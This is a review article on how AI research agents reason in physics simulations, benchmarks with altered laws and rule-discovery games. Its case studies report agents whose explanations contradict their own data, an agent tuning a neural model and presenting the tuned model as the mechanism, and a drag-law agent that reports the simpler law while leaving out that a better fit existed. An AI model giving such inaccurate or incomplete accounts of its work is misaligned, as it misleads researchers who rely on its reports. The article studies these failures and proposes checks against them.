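Eulig ran Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code scaffold twenty times, five with each of four prompts. The agent could run up to six simulations of 50 particles each, at distances between 10 and 25 metres, and nobody intervened until it submitted its report. Every prompt said that a real detector records only about ten pulses per event and that the method had to work with that few.

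With the open-ended prompt, the agent had to determine whether arrival times at a single sensor could distinguish the particles. With the five-step prompt, it had to answer the same question, but only after planning its plots, running the simulations, looking for follow-up plots and writing a section on what could be wrong. A third prompt included the formula for the early share and the physics behind it. The last included a partly false account of the physics, and the agent had to compute both the early share and the spread, pick the best measure and explain why it worked.

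Eulig also ran Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro once with each prompt.

| Prompt | Main measure in the five Claude runs | Wrong explanation, Claude | Wrong explanation, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | Skewness of arrival times (2), photon count (2), median arrival time (1) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Five steps | Photon count (3), a weighted combination of measures (1), share in the first 20 ns (1) | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
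| Formula given | Early share (5) | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Misleading background | Early share (1), spread of the first ten photons (1), time span of the first ten photons (1), spread of all photons (1), photon count (1) | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |

Claude found no timing measure that worked at all the distances in any open-ended run. In three runs, the agents used a measure similar to the early share, but they defined "early" as the first 20–25% of each event's duration rather than a fixed number of nanoseconds. By this definition, 92% of the photons from electrons were early at 10 metres, compared with 69% for muons. The agents attributed this to a compact shower concentrating its light in a sharp leading edge.

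The real cause was brightness, since an electron event at 10 metres typically had 114 photons and a muon event 14. An event with more photons is more likely to include a few very late ones, which lengthen the event and so widen its first-quarter window. If one event lasts 100 nanoseconds and another 20, their windows are 25 and 5 nanoseconds. A shower that delivers its light over 10 nanoseconds can therefore score high in the longer event without having a sharp edge. At 25 metres, where both particles produce about four photons, the difference disappeared. When Eulig applied a fixed one-nanosecond window to the same events, muons led at 10 metres by 37% to 17%.

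None of these three agents had computed the fixed-window share, so they did not overlook a number in their own tables. They also noticed that the difference faded with distance and limited their claims accordingly. Their mistake was closer to leaving a hypothesis untested than to ignoring evidence. But they could easily have tested it, since the simulator's output listed each photon's arrival time and the process that produced it.

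With the five-step prompt, none of five Claude runs gave a wrong explanation, but four of them gave no explanation at all. When those four reached the step on what could be wrong, they abandoned timing and settled on the photon count or a weighted combination of measures, without offering a mechanism for it. The photon count does separate the particles at 10 metres in a simulation with a fixed energy, but the question was about arrival times, and an event in a real detector may be bright only because it is close. The fifth run kept to timing but used a window of 20 nanoseconds. Abbasi and colleagues found that even 14 nanoseconds is too wide to preserve much of the difference when the particle passes within about 20 metres.

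With the formula, all five agents computed the early share correctly and warned that it became unreliable at 25 metres. The prompt had given them most of the explanation and asked them to look for limitations, including the effect of low photon counts, so their success shows they could carry out a specified analysis. *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues, 2026) describes much larger analyses of this kind. Given particle-collision data, a description of how physicists organise an analysis, and earlier papers, the agents selected events, estimated uncertainties and wrote up measurements without supervision during the analysis. Moreno and colleagues still require experts to check everything before it counts as a scientific result.

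### Episode 19

The misleading prompt stated that muons should have a larger spread of arrival times because their light comes from many points along a track. It also stated, falsely, that electrons should have more early light because their showers are compact.

All five Claude agents computed the early share, saw that muons had more early light, and rejected the false claim. In the run that Eulig labels episode 19, the agent's figures for the one-nanosecond window were clear at the two shorter distances:

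| Distance | Muon photons in the first nanosecond | Electron photons in the first nanosecond |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 36.5% | 17.0% |
| 20 m | 36.5% | 20.0% |
| 25 m | 36.3% | 33.8% |

The agent now had data supporting the measure that IceCube's physicists favour. It rejected that measure, saying the direction of the difference was not robust, although muons led at all three distances in this table. It chose the spread instead, explaining that the range of points from which a muon emits light and the angle of that light produce an intrinsic spread of 10–15 nanoseconds.

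At 10 metres, the agent measured a spread of 6.73 nanoseconds for muons and 6.52 for electrons. The muon figure is well below the range the agent had just given, and the two values are almost equal at the distance where its geometric account predicts the clearest separation. The agent also called the spread robust to the limit of ten pulses per event, which is hard to reconcile with how much the spread depends on a few late photons. The spread did separate the particles at 20 and 25 metres, so a grader who checked only that result would have passed the run.

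Eulig concludes that an agent can be honest and still give an unsound explanation within one run. The agent gave up a claim from its instructions when the data contradicted it, then defended another claim that the data also contradicted. The second claim came partly from the prompt, which had already attributed the muon's larger spread to the range of distances its light travels. The agent repeated that largely wrong explanation and added a number.

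The task required the agent to compute the early share for both particles, which put the false claim next to a number that refuted it. The task also required the agent to compare the spreads, but not to test why they differed. To do that, the agent would have had to work out what the explanation predicted and check the prediction against its table. Other agents did better with the same prompt, so the wording can't be the whole cause.

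A preference for its own choice may have contributed. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models become more confident in an answer when they can see they gave it earlier, and then tend to keep it despite contrary advice. Episode 19 fits that finding, but Eulig did not test for this preference.

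### Opposite explanations of the same pattern

Under the five-step prompt, both Gemini agents measured the spread and found that it was larger for electrons at 10 metres and larger for muons further out.

| Spread in nanoseconds (muon / electron) | 10 m | 20 m | 25 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.73 / 5.68 | 10.25 / 9.10 | 8.84 / 6.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.27 / 5.98 | 10.24 / 8.35 | 11.89 / 6.96 |

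Flash wrote that electrons have the larger spread at every distance, because a shower broadens the light. Pro wrote that muons do, because of the geometry of Cherenkov light. Both physical arguments were plausible, but each model's own table contradicted its general rule. Pro also recommended a cut-off at 10 metres that would label events with a large spread as muons, although in its data those events were more often electrons.

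The third Gemini case is harder to judge. Under the misleading prompt, Flash rejected the false claim about early light and chose the spread as a "robust indicator" of muons. In its measurements, muons had the larger spread at 10 and 20 metres, but at 25 metres the spread was 8.04 nanoseconds for muons and 8.89 for electrons. Flash reported the reversal, attributed it to increased scattering and kept its rule. Eulig counts this as a wrong explanation. But muons usually had the larger spread at 25 metres across all the runs, so the reversal was probably chance. Flash had some reason to keep the rule, but it should have simulated more particles before naming a cause.

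Eulig's conference abstract counts four Gemini cases, while the later version of the paper counts three because it reclassifies an open-ended run. In that run, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed almost complete separation at 10 metres, but the AUC recomputed from the run's data was 0.56, barely better than chance. The result was therefore wrong as well as the explanation, and outcome scoring would have caught the error.

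### Scoring the result, the explanation and the honesty

Eulig proposes that evaluations score three things separately. Outcome is whether the claimed separation reappears when someone recomputes it. Mechanism fidelity is whether the explanation agrees with the data. Epistemic honesty is whether the agent follows the evidence when it conflicts with what the agent was told. Episode 19 passes on outcome and honesty but fails on mechanism fidelity, a failure that a single score or a test of honesty alone would hide.

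He accepts that the outcome is enough when people will use a method only under the conditions they tested. But scientists also use explanations to predict what will happen under other conditions. A physicist who believed that compact showers produce a sharp leading edge would expect to see one at 25 metres, and might design a detector to look for it.

His main check tests the explanation under changed conditions:

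1. Extract the agent's explanation of why its measure separates the particles.
2. Turn it into a prediction for a nearby condition that the agent did not use to support the claim, such as another distance.
3. Find or simulate data for that condition.
4. If the prediction fails, send the claim to a person for review.

Zhang and Li had to edit datasets and rerun the agent to see whether its answer changed. The check used here needs only the agent's claim and at most one more simulation, and in Eulig's cases the necessary data already existed. It caught episode 19 and the three Gemini cases.

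The result of the test depends on how the evaluator writes the prediction. Eulig's protocol asks for a direction, such as "muons have the larger spread". Episode 19 would have passed that test at 10 metres, by 6.73 to 6.52. It would have failed only if the evaluator had tested the agent's figure of 10–15 nanoseconds, or the implication that the difference should be greatest close to the sensor. With 50 particles per run, the prediction that muons have the larger spread at 10 metres would fail in 40% of runs. An evaluator would need more particles, or a margin of error, to tell a false explanation from an unlucky sample.

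The check did not suit the three open-ended Claude runs, because those agents had not claimed that their measure worked at every distance. For those runs, Eulig recomputed the known measure on each agent's own data and found that the results contradicted the agent's account of the leading edge. This method works for replications and for benchmarks with an established answer, but on a new problem there is no known measure to recompute.

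Together the two checks catch all seven cases. Eulig designed them after classifying the runs, so this result doesn't show how many new cases they would catch. An explanation that passes both checks may still be wrong.

### How much 28 runs can show

Eulig claims only that this failure exists, and five runs per prompt can't establish how common it is. If the five-step prompt made no difference, all three wrong explanations would still fall among the open-ended runs one time in twelve. None of five agents found the early share, but all five used it once they had the formula. That split would occur by chance only one time in 252, although it is also less surprising.

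Eulig alone designed the task, wrote the prompts and classified the runs. He is an expert on this measurement, and he released the simulation data so that others can recompute the numbers. But classifying a run also requires judging whether a sentence in a report is a general claim or a loose description, and a second physicist might have classified the Flash run with the reversal at 25 metres differently. All the runs concern one problem in one simulator, and the Gemini agents used a simpler scaffold than the Claude agents, so the model may not be the reason the two groups responded differently to the five-step prompt.

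The agents probably got little help from remembering *WaνePID*, which appeared in November 2025, less than three months before Claude Opus 4.6. No open-ended run proposed its measure. The agents did know the general physics of muons and showers, which made their wrong explanations sound convincing. Only a simulation with altered physical laws could prevent them from relying on that knowledge.

The models are no longer near the top of the rankings. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6* ranks that model 42nd of 248, down from second at its release in February 2026. *EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 26 research problems in six sciences. The agents ran experiments in simulators and submitted a mechanism, both as a written explanation and as a program that makes predictions. Geng and colleagues scored the predictions, then two LLM judges decided whether the mechanism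 supported each of 306 insights that specialists considered important. GPT-6 Astra scored 47.4% on prediction, close to the 48.8% for mechanisms that human scientists had found. It scored only 29.4% on insights, compared with 69.7% for the human mechanisms.

The comparison with humans is somewhat unfair, because many of the insights came from the human scientists' own work. Comparing agents with each other avoids this problem. Claude Fable 5.1 matched Astra's 47.4% on prediction, but its insight score of 42.4% differed from Astra's by 13 percentage points.

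## Simulated worlds with altered laws: does the agent follow the data or the textbook?

Prior knowledge of physics helped the agents in Eulig's study. An experimenter can remove that help by changing the law behind a simulation while keeping the task the same. Real gravity weakens with the square of the distance, $F \propto r^{-2}$. If the simulator uses $r^{-2.3}$, an agent that works from its measurements should report an exponent near 2.3, while an agent that works from memory will report 2. Under the real law both would report 2, so we could not tell them apart.

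*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) has 324 tasks across 12 areas of physics, in which agents experiment on a simulated system to find an altered law. It has since become a common test bed. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026), which reuses it, lists 27 versions of the task per area, varying the difficulty of the equation, the alteration and the complexity of the surrounding system. Zheng and colleagues found that the best models could recover altered laws, but did much worse when the system was complex or the measurements were noisy. A code interpreter made some of the stronger models worse, because they stopped exploring early and settled for a formula that fitted well enough.

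### SciGame's paired worlds

An agent may score low on altered laws because its memory of the published laws gets in the way, or simply because the altered laws are harder to find. *SCIGAME* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore built every world twice, once with the published law and once with an altered one, and allowed the same experiments in both. It used 20 laws from the history of science and 24 relations from papers published after the models' training data ended. For example, a pendulum's period does not depend on the mass of its bob, but in one altered world it grows with the fourth root of the mass.

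In the easier task, the agent receives a formula that blends the published law $g$ with the altered law $g'$:

$$G(x;s) = (1-s)\,g(x) + s\,g'(x)$$

The agent has to work out whether $s$ is 0 or 1. In the harder task, it has to find the law without being given candidates. Agents did each task with no observations, with four preset observations, and with experiments of their own choosing. A submitted formula meets the weaker standard if all its predictions on hidden inputs fall within a set tolerance, and the stricter one if it also matches the true law exactly.

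Zhao and colleagues tested nine models, five of them from OpenAI. The table gives the share of runs on historical laws that met the weaker standard, for the newest OpenAI model in the study and a weaker model.

| Task and observations | GPT-6 Astra, published law | GPT-6 Astra, altered law | GPT-5.6 Luna, published law | GPT-5.6 Luna, altered law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between the laws, no data | 98% | 0% | 87% | 2% |
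| Choose between the laws, four observations | 100% | 100% | 95% | 45% |
| Find the law, four observations | 100% | 20% | 92% | 15% |
| Find the law, own experiments | 100% | 95% | 75% | 28% |

Without data, Astra almost always picked the textbook law. Four observations were enough to make it pick the altered law every time that law was true, so it readily abandoned the textbook law when the altered one was offered as an option. Luna did much worse on altered laws with the same amount of data. It probably relied on the familiar law, although some altered formulas also have extra terms, which makes them harder to reproduce.

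When Astra had to find the altered law by its own experiments, it predicted within tolerance in 57 of 60 runs but wrote down the exact law in only one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that familiar knowledge keeps models from accepting altered relations, but their own check makes this unlikely for Astra. When they tested each world's true formula on data from its twin, it always failed the prediction test. The runs that predicted the altered world within tolerance therefore can't have submitted the unmodified textbook law. Astra had instead found a formula that predicted well, though usually not the one in the simulator. The researchers also observed that strong models tend to fit polynomials where a physicist would look for a physical hypothesis. A polynomial can follow a curve closely over the tested range and be badly wrong outside it.

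The recent papers provide another comparison, because no model could have memorised their relations. Using its own experiments, Astra recovered 19% of the published relations exactly and 17% of the altered ones, compared with 63% and 2% for historical laws. Much of the historical gap may therefore come from Astra remembering famous laws. The comparison is rough, because the researchers altered the two collections in different ways.

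Astra was weaker at choosing experiments. With eight observations, it predicted altered versions of the recent relations within tolerance in 65% of runs when the observations were preset, and in 31% when it chose them itself. It reached 99% only because it could keep experimenting, and one of its runs took 485 observations.

An LLM judge also scored the explanations. On the altered recent relations, another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, averaged 0.82 out of 1 for explanation and 0.06 for prediction when it chose its own experiments. The judge gave credit for correctly describing how each input affects the output, which an agent can do even when its formula gives the wrong numbers. In Eulig's episode 19, by contrast, the result held up but the explanation did not.

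### The drag run and the gravity runs

Chauhan (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, reports partial results from a similar project, Synthetic Universes. The plan was for 60 runs, covering six kinds of physical system with five random starts each, under both the familiar law and an altered one. The paper reports 22 graded runs, only two of them in familiar worlds. That is too few familiar runs to show whether agents do worse when the law conflicts with what they know, and Chauhan does not claim that they do.

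The agent ran in Claude Code, where it received a table of observations with neutral variable names and could analyse it in Python. Chauhan ran each reported law forward to see whether it predicted the rest of the trajectory and a new one from a different starting point, and also compared the law's mathematical form with that of the law in the simulator.

| Altered worlds | Law recovered | Law missed |
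|---|---|---|
| Predictions passed | 2 runs | 6 runs |
| Predictions failed | 3 runs | 7 runs |

The grading software could not read the other two answers. Overall, 8 of 20 runs predicted well and 5 of 20 recovered the law.

Drag accounts for most of the runs that predicted well with the wrong law. In the familiar version, the force that slows a moving object is proportional to its speed $v$, and in the altered version to $v^{1.6}$. All five drag runs passed the prediction test, but only one recovered the altered exponent. One agent let the exponent vary and got a best fit near 1.54, then reported the familiar linear law because it was simpler. That law still passed the test, with errors of 0.023 on the rest of the trajectory and 0.084 on the new one, where the limit was 0.10.

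The test was lenient because the object slows down under either law, so the predicted paths converge. The range of speeds in the data also matters. If the fastest speed is twice the slowest, a linear law matched to the middle of the range gets the force wrong by only about a fifth at either end. If the fastest is ten times the slowest, the force is off by a factor of two at each end.

The gravity runs went the other way. Four of five agents recovered an exponent near 2.3, and one explained that it had rejected 2 because of apsidal precession, the gradual turning of an orbit. Under an inverse-square force, an orbiting body returns to its closest point in the same direction every time. For a nearly circular orbit under a force $r^{-p}$, the angle from one closest approach to the next is

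$$\frac{360^\circ}{\sqrt{3-p}}$$

The orbiting body sweeps 360° between closest approaches when $p=2$, so the closest point of a textbook orbit stays fixed. When $p=2.3$, the body sweeps about 430°, and the closest point moves by about 70° on each orbit.

Only one of the five gravity runs passed the prediction test. Chauhan thinks small errors probably built up over many orbits. For instance, an agent that estimated an exponent of 2.28 would have found the law almost exactly, but it would place the closest point about 6° off after one orbit and 60° off after ten.

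The gravity runs show that an agent can give up one of the best-known laws in physics when the data contradict it. The neutral variable names may have made this easier, as hiding the gene names did in the single-cell experiment. In the drag run, the agent had the better law in its analysis but did not choose it. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), which tested agents on 118 problems from current research, also found that they do not consistently pick the best law among their own candidates.

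### Checking that the data can tell the laws apart

An agent that reports the textbook law has made no mistake if its data fit the altered law equally well. By Bayes' rule, such data leave the odds between the two laws unchanged, and the textbook law was more probable to begin with. Before a benchmark counts that answer as a failure, its designers have to show that the data could have distinguished the two laws, which statisticians call a question of identifiability.

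Chauhan proposes to check it by having a computer fit two models to the same observations, one with the textbook exponent and one with a free exponent. The free exponent always fits at least as well, because it can take the textbook value. The comparison therefore uses the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises each extra parameter. For $N$ observations, a mean squared error $E$ and $k$ fitted parameters,

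$$\text{BIC} = N\ln E + k\ln N$$

and the model with the lower BIC wins. Suppose there are 200 observations. If the textbook law's error is 20% larger, its BIC is worse by 36.5 for the poorer fit and better by 5.3 for having one parameter fewer, so the free exponent wins easily. If the error is only 1% larger, the figures are 2.0 and 5.3, and the textbook law wins. The fitted alternative must also pass the prediction tests itself.

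Chauhan had not finished the check, so we don't know whether the drag agent's appeal to simplicity was right by this measure. The free fit landed close to the true exponent of 1.6, which suggests that the data held some information about it, but without a margin of error we can't say how much. Chauhan also planned 40 runs that would show agents more and more of an orbit, or a wider range of a spring's motion, to see whether they recover the law more often as the evidence improves.

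The check by Zhao and colleagues is complete, but it shows only that the two laws differ somewhere in the permitted range, and an agent might not have looked there. For example, one of their alterations replaces a variable with its square, so the two laws agree wherever that variable equals 1. Four observations may also be too few to reveal an unfamiliar law, though they can be enough to determine the constants in a familiar one. This probably explains much of Astra's fall from 100% to 20% with preset observations.

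The designer of a simulated world can also misjudge what its data show. Chauhan built one family of worlds around conserved quantities, and the agents repeatedly found a simple conserved quantity that was not supposed to exist. The data supported their finding, so Chauhan set that family aside until the simulator is fixed.

### Many mechanisms behind the same data

Testing a law against one rival leaves out others that might fit. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, argues that when researchers look for mechanisms in observational data, many incompatible mechanisms would usually have produced the same observations. Neither good predictions nor a coherent explanation therefore shows that someone has found the real one. A question about the mechanism is identified only if every mechanism compatible with the data and the stated assumptions gives the same answer.

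His example is Gregor Mendel's peas. Mendel crossed plants that had round yellow peas with plants that had wrinkled green ones, then crossed the offspring with each other. His theory predicts round yellow, round green, wrinkled yellow and wrinkled green peas in the ratio 9:3:3:1. A rule with no inheritance in it predicts the same ratio if it flips one weighted coin for shape and another for colour, each giving the dominant trait three times out of four. Counting more peas from the same cross can't distinguish the two. Crossing the first-generation plants with wrinkled green ones can, because Mendel's theory then predicts equal numbers of all four types, while the coins still give 9:3:3:1.

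McCormick also proves a general limit for cases where two mechanisms produce exactly the same distribution of data but give different answers to a question. Any procedure that turns the data into an answer will behave identically under both mechanisms. Its probabilities of giving the first answer and the second add up to at most 1, so it is wrong at least half the time under at least one of the mechanisms. Overcoming this limit requires a different kind of observation.

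None of this is unique to AI. McCormick worries that language models turn a set of possible explanations into one fluent story, quickly and at scale, though he leaves open how often this happens. He asks anyone who claims a mechanism to state the assumptions behind it, test it where rival explanations predict a different result, or report which rivals have not been ruled out.

McCormick accepts that preferring the simplest explanation often works, but considers simplicity an assumption that the researcher should declare along with the alternatives it excludes. The drag agent met part of this standard by giving simplicity as its reason, but it left out what its user most needed to know, that an exponent of about 1.5 fitted better. McCormick also accepts that partial evidence is useful, as long as nobody presents it as the discovery of a mechanism.

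### A simulator with missing physics

*SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) tested whether agents notice when a model supplied to them is wrong. The agent has to measure how well a plate of unknown material conducts heat, how much heat it stores and how fast it loses heat to the air. It starts with data from one heating experiment, may design four more, and can fit a heat-flow simulator to the results. For each property, it reports a range that it is 95% sure contains the true value.

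In some tasks the simulator leaves out physics that affects the plate, such as a glued joint, heat loss through the sides, or a conductivity that changes with temperature. The "real" plate is a more detailed simulation, so the researchers know the true values. They ran nine models three times on each of 93 tasks, for a total of 2,511 runs.

Even when the physics was missing, the 95% ranges should have contained the truth about 95% of the time. The table also shows how often the agent named the missing effect. An answer counted only if two LLM judges agreed that it named the effect.

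| Agent at default settings | Ranges that contained the truth | Runs that named the missing effect |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% | 89% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 35% |

The other six models scored between 20% and 56% on the first measure. Giving very wide ranges would not have been a good strategy, because the main score is a penalty that adds the width of a range to 40 times the distance by which it misses, both on a logarithmic scale.

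In one practice task, the true conductivity was 0.70 and rose with temperature, an effect the simulator did not model. Opus heated the sample strongly each time and reported 1.2, with a range of 0.80 to 1.75. But its two fits had given different values at different temperatures, and extending a straight line through them to room temperature gives 0.71. Astra also ran experiments with gentle heating, where the missing effect hardly mattered, and reported 0.70, with a range of 0.68 to 0.72.

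Opus had evidence that something was wrong, because its final fit in the tasks with missing physics typically missed the data by 21 times the measurement noise, compared with 1.4 times for Astra. But in every one of these runs, all the current Claude models and Astra predicted a hidden measurement within their stated range. A benchmark that scored only that prediction would have missed the error in the properties, just as the prediction test passed the linear drag law.

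Naming the missing effect did not guarantee a correct measurement. When Opus named it, its ranges contained the true value 77% of the time. Astra's ranges contained the true value 82% of the time even when it did not name the effect, because it had chosen experiments in which the simulator was accurate. An agent can therefore respond well to evidence without writing down the right explanation, and a grader who reads only its conclusions would miss this.

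Weston and colleagues also tried to improve the weaker Claude models. Telling them to widen their ranges changed nothing. Telling them to find conditions in which the simulator works brought their estimates closer to the truth but also narrowed their ranges, so the ranges contained the truth only 0 to 7 percentage points more often. Raising the reasoning setting helped far more. At the second-highest setting, Opus named the missing effect in 92% of runs and its ranges contained the truth 97% of the time, though it wrote about 13 times as much text. Older and open-weight models gained almost nothing from higher settings.

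These results all concern one kind of measurement, which the researchers chose so that they could trace each error to its cause. They are good evidence that some agents can detect and work around a faulty model, and that a result at default settings may understate what an agent can do.

### Prediction without insight

The designers of all these simulations know the true law, but Geng and colleagues used problems that scientists have only partly solved. Each agent had up to four hours and 1,000 rounds of experiment per problem. The best agents nearly matched mechanisms proposed by humans on prediction but fell well behind on insight. Mechanisms also had to satisfy basic scientific constraints for the field, and the agents' mechanisms failed this test on 10 to 17 of the 26 problems, while the human ones failed on none.

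The judges could run the simulator to work out what a mechanism implied. When Geng and colleagues took the simulator away from the judges, Claude Fable 5.1's insight score fell from 42.4% to 22.7%. Much of the model's credit had therefore come from insights that a judge could derive from the mechanism by running further experiments.

Part of the gap depends on what the agent is trying to do. The instructions already said that insight would count. When the researchers also gave Fable the list of insight questions for two problems, the insight part of its combined score rose by 32.5 percentage points on one and 15.8 on the other, but scientists facing a new phenomenon have no such list.

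Specialists who read some of the experiment logs found agents that had rejected mechanisms because the evidence contradicted them. They also found an agent that had tuned the strength of connections between neurons until a model gave the desired response, then presented the tuned model as the mechanism. In a problem about a fusion reactor, Fable recognised that one of its results might be an artefact of a numerical setting. It could have lowered the setting and rerun the simulation, but it didn't.

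## Rule-discovery games: do models try to refute their own guesses?

Since 1960, psychologists have used a number game to study whether people choose tests that could prove their own guesses wrong. The game is simple enough that a researcher can record every guess and test. Language models have now played several versions of it.

### The 2-4-6 task

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960), Wason told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 conformed to a simple rule. To find the rule, they wrote down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and he told them whether each set conformed. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. If they were wrong, they carried on until they found the rule, gave up or ran past 45 minutes.

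The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Six participants got it right at their first announcement, and 21 had found it by the end. Those who first announced a wrong rule, most often "numbers rising by two", had tried fewer than four sets on average before doing so, compared with eight for the six who were right first time.

After participants were told that the rule they had announced was wrong, just over half of the sets of numbers they tried next still fitted it. One man announced that the numbers must rise by regular steps, was told this was wrong, and immediately announced the same rule in different words.

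### When a fitting test can refute a guess

Suppose a player guesses "even numbers rising by two" and tries 8, 10, 12. This set fits the guess, but it also fits the true rule, as does every other set of even numbers rising by two. A player who tries only such sets will always get a yes and never learn that the guess is too narrow. To learn that, the player has to try a set that breaks the guess, such as 1, 2, 3, and get a yes. A set like 6, 4, 2 also breaks the guess, but it gets a no, as the guess predicts.

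With a different hidden rule, the same habit of testing could work well:

| Hidden rule | Sets that fit the guess | Sets that break the guess |
|---|---|---|
| Any rising numbers | Can never refute it | 1, 2, 3 gets a yes and refutes it |
| Positive even numbers rising by two | −6, −4, −2 gets a no and refutes it | Can never refute it |
| Any three positive numbers | −6, −4, −2 gets a no and refutes it | 1, 2, 3 gets a yes and refutes it |

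People's preference for tests that fit their guess became known as confirmation bias. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that this name is often wrong and called the habit a positive test strategy. They pointed out that Popper advised looking for the cases most likely to prove you wrong, which may well be cases that fit your hypothesis.

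They also worked out when this is so. Let $z^+$ be the chance that a case fitting the guess turns out to break the rule, and $z^-$ the chance that a case outside the guess turns out to obey it. If the guess and the rule each cover the same fraction $p$ of all cases, then

$$\frac{z^+}{z^-}=\frac{1-p}{p}$$

For example, suppose 100 people in 10,000 have a disease, and a doctor picks out 100 people as having it but is right about only 60. The doctor has wrongly included 40 healthy people and missed 40 sick ones. Examining someone the doctor picked will expose an error 40% of the time, compared with about 0.4% for one of the other 9,900 people.

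Scientists often study rare things, so positive tests, which try cases that fit the guess, are often the better choice. They fail in the 2-4-6 task because the guess, even numbers rising by two, is much narrower than the rule, which is any rising numbers. About one in six random sets of three numbers is rising, while only a tiny fraction are even numbers rising by two, and all of those fit the rule.

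### Number games for language models

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) turned the task into 80 games. Each game opens with three numbers that satisfy four different rules, one of which is the hidden rule. For example, −9, 55, −71 fits "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of 3". In each of 45 rounds, the model states a guess, proposes a test and gets a yes or no.

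Jhaveri and colleagues ran six models that reason before answering and five that don't. Three Qwen3 models appear in both groups because their reasoning can be switched off. A language model turned each guess into a short program that checked whether the next test fitted the guess. They divided the number of tests that didn't fit the current guess by the number that did, counting up to the first correct guess. A low ratio means the model mostly ran positive tests.

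With ordinary instructions, every model had a ratio below 1, from 0.14 to 0.72. Success rates ranged from 6% for the smallest Qwen3 model without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o solved 9 of the 80 games, all with its first guess, so its tests never led it to the correct rule.

These numbers are hard to compare with the human ones. A game counts as solved if any of the model's guesses was right, even if the model then dropped it, whereas the students announced a rule only when they were confident. The ratios are also calculated differently. Wason reported 1.79 for participants who were right first time and 0.24 for those who were wrong, but he compared each set with every reason the person had given so far. Someone who kept changing their mind could therefore score high without ever trying a set that conflicted with their current idea. One of the six successful students tried only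 sets that fitted the reasons she wrote beside them.

The researchers then tried two kinds of instructions that psychologists had developed for people. Think-in-Opposites tells the model to pick one feature of an example, such as its order, and test a set that is opposite in that respect. Dual-Goal calls the sets that obey the rule DAX and all others MED, and asks for a rule for each. In an earlier experiment that Klayman and Ha describe, people given these labels solved the 2-4-6 task more often while testing even fewer sets that didn't fit their guess. They treated MED as a second hypothesis and tried examples that fitted it, which also tested the limits of DAX.

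| Average | Ordinary instructions | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, six models with reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Ratio, six models with reasoning | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Success, five models without reasoning | 19% | 25% | 13% |
| Ratio, five models without reasoning | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The improvement from 42% to 56% in the paper's abstract is the average for the models with reasoning. Without reasoning, Think-in-Opposites helped a little and Dual-Goal made performance worse.

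The ratio explains only part of these results. Switching on reasoning in the middle-sized Qwen3 model raised its success from 23% to 34%, although its ratio fell from 0.72 to 0.19. Another model, QwQ-32B, gained nine percentage points from Think-in-Opposites with almost no change in its ratio. The instructions also explain how to interpret the answer to each test, which may have helped as much as the encouragement to test cases that don't fit the guess. The effects also varied widely with the type of rule. Dual-Goal raised Gemini's success on rules about positive and negative numbers from 40% to 93%, but lowered it on rules about odd and even numbers from 87% to 53%.

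A low ratio isn't always a mistake in these games either. The researchers say that their rules are generally broad, but one of them is "all cube numbers", and fewer than one set in 10,000 satisfies it. If the model guesses "at least one odd number" in that game, almost any set that fits the guess will break the rule and so refute the guess.

Jhaveri and colleagues also tried to get Qwen3 models to keep the benefit of Think-in-Opposites without its instructions. They trained the models on responses produced under those instructions, but removed the instructions from the prompts. A model trained on its own responses did about as well as it had with the instructions. The smallest model's success almost tripled when it was trained on the largest model's responses. The training also helped in a different game, where models had to work out which objects switch on a machine, though it helped less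 than giving the instructions directly.

The trained models then attempted competition mathematics problems, with up to five retries after a wrong answer. The smallest model solved 60% of one set, compared with 33% before training. The largest went from 73% to 80%, a difference that could easily be chance. The improvement is encouraging, but the grader identified the wrong answers, so the models only had to find new answers, not refute their own.

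### Word games in which the first guess is too narrow

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) criticises that study for not tracking how each guess relates to the hidden rule. Its 100 games are designed so that the player usually starts with a guess that is too narrow. The hidden rule is a broad category, such as animals, and the three opening examples come from a narrower one inside it, such as vertebrates. A player that guesses "vertebrates" will get a yes for every vertebrate it tries, and has to try something like a beetle to discover that the rule is broader. The categories come from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning.

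The player has up to 20 turns. In each turn, it either tests three items or submits a final guess and learns whether the guess was right. Of the twelve models tested, GPT-5.2-Chat did best, solving 75% of games, and GPT-5-Nano did worst, solving 12%. The best model without reasoning solved 41%.

Models that ran fewer positive tests, meaning tests that fit their current guess, usually solved more games. Only 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were positive, compared with 66% to 82% for the models without reasoning. In a regression by Bertolazzi and colleagues, the odds of solving a game were about an eighth as high when 75% of its tests were positive as when 25% were. This is partly by design, since the games reward testing outside the guess. To check that the design had worked, the researchers had GPT-5-Mini label how the guess related to the rule at every test. For almost all the models, the guess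 was too narrow in more than half of the tests.

The feedback could be wrong because each model also judged its own games. Most judges agreed with a human annotator 85% to 95% of the time, and even a judge that is right 95% of the time has about a 40% chance of making at least one mistake in ten tests. The researchers found that the judge's errors had little effect on success, but the annotator had checked only one test and one guess per game, so most errors would have gone unnoticed.

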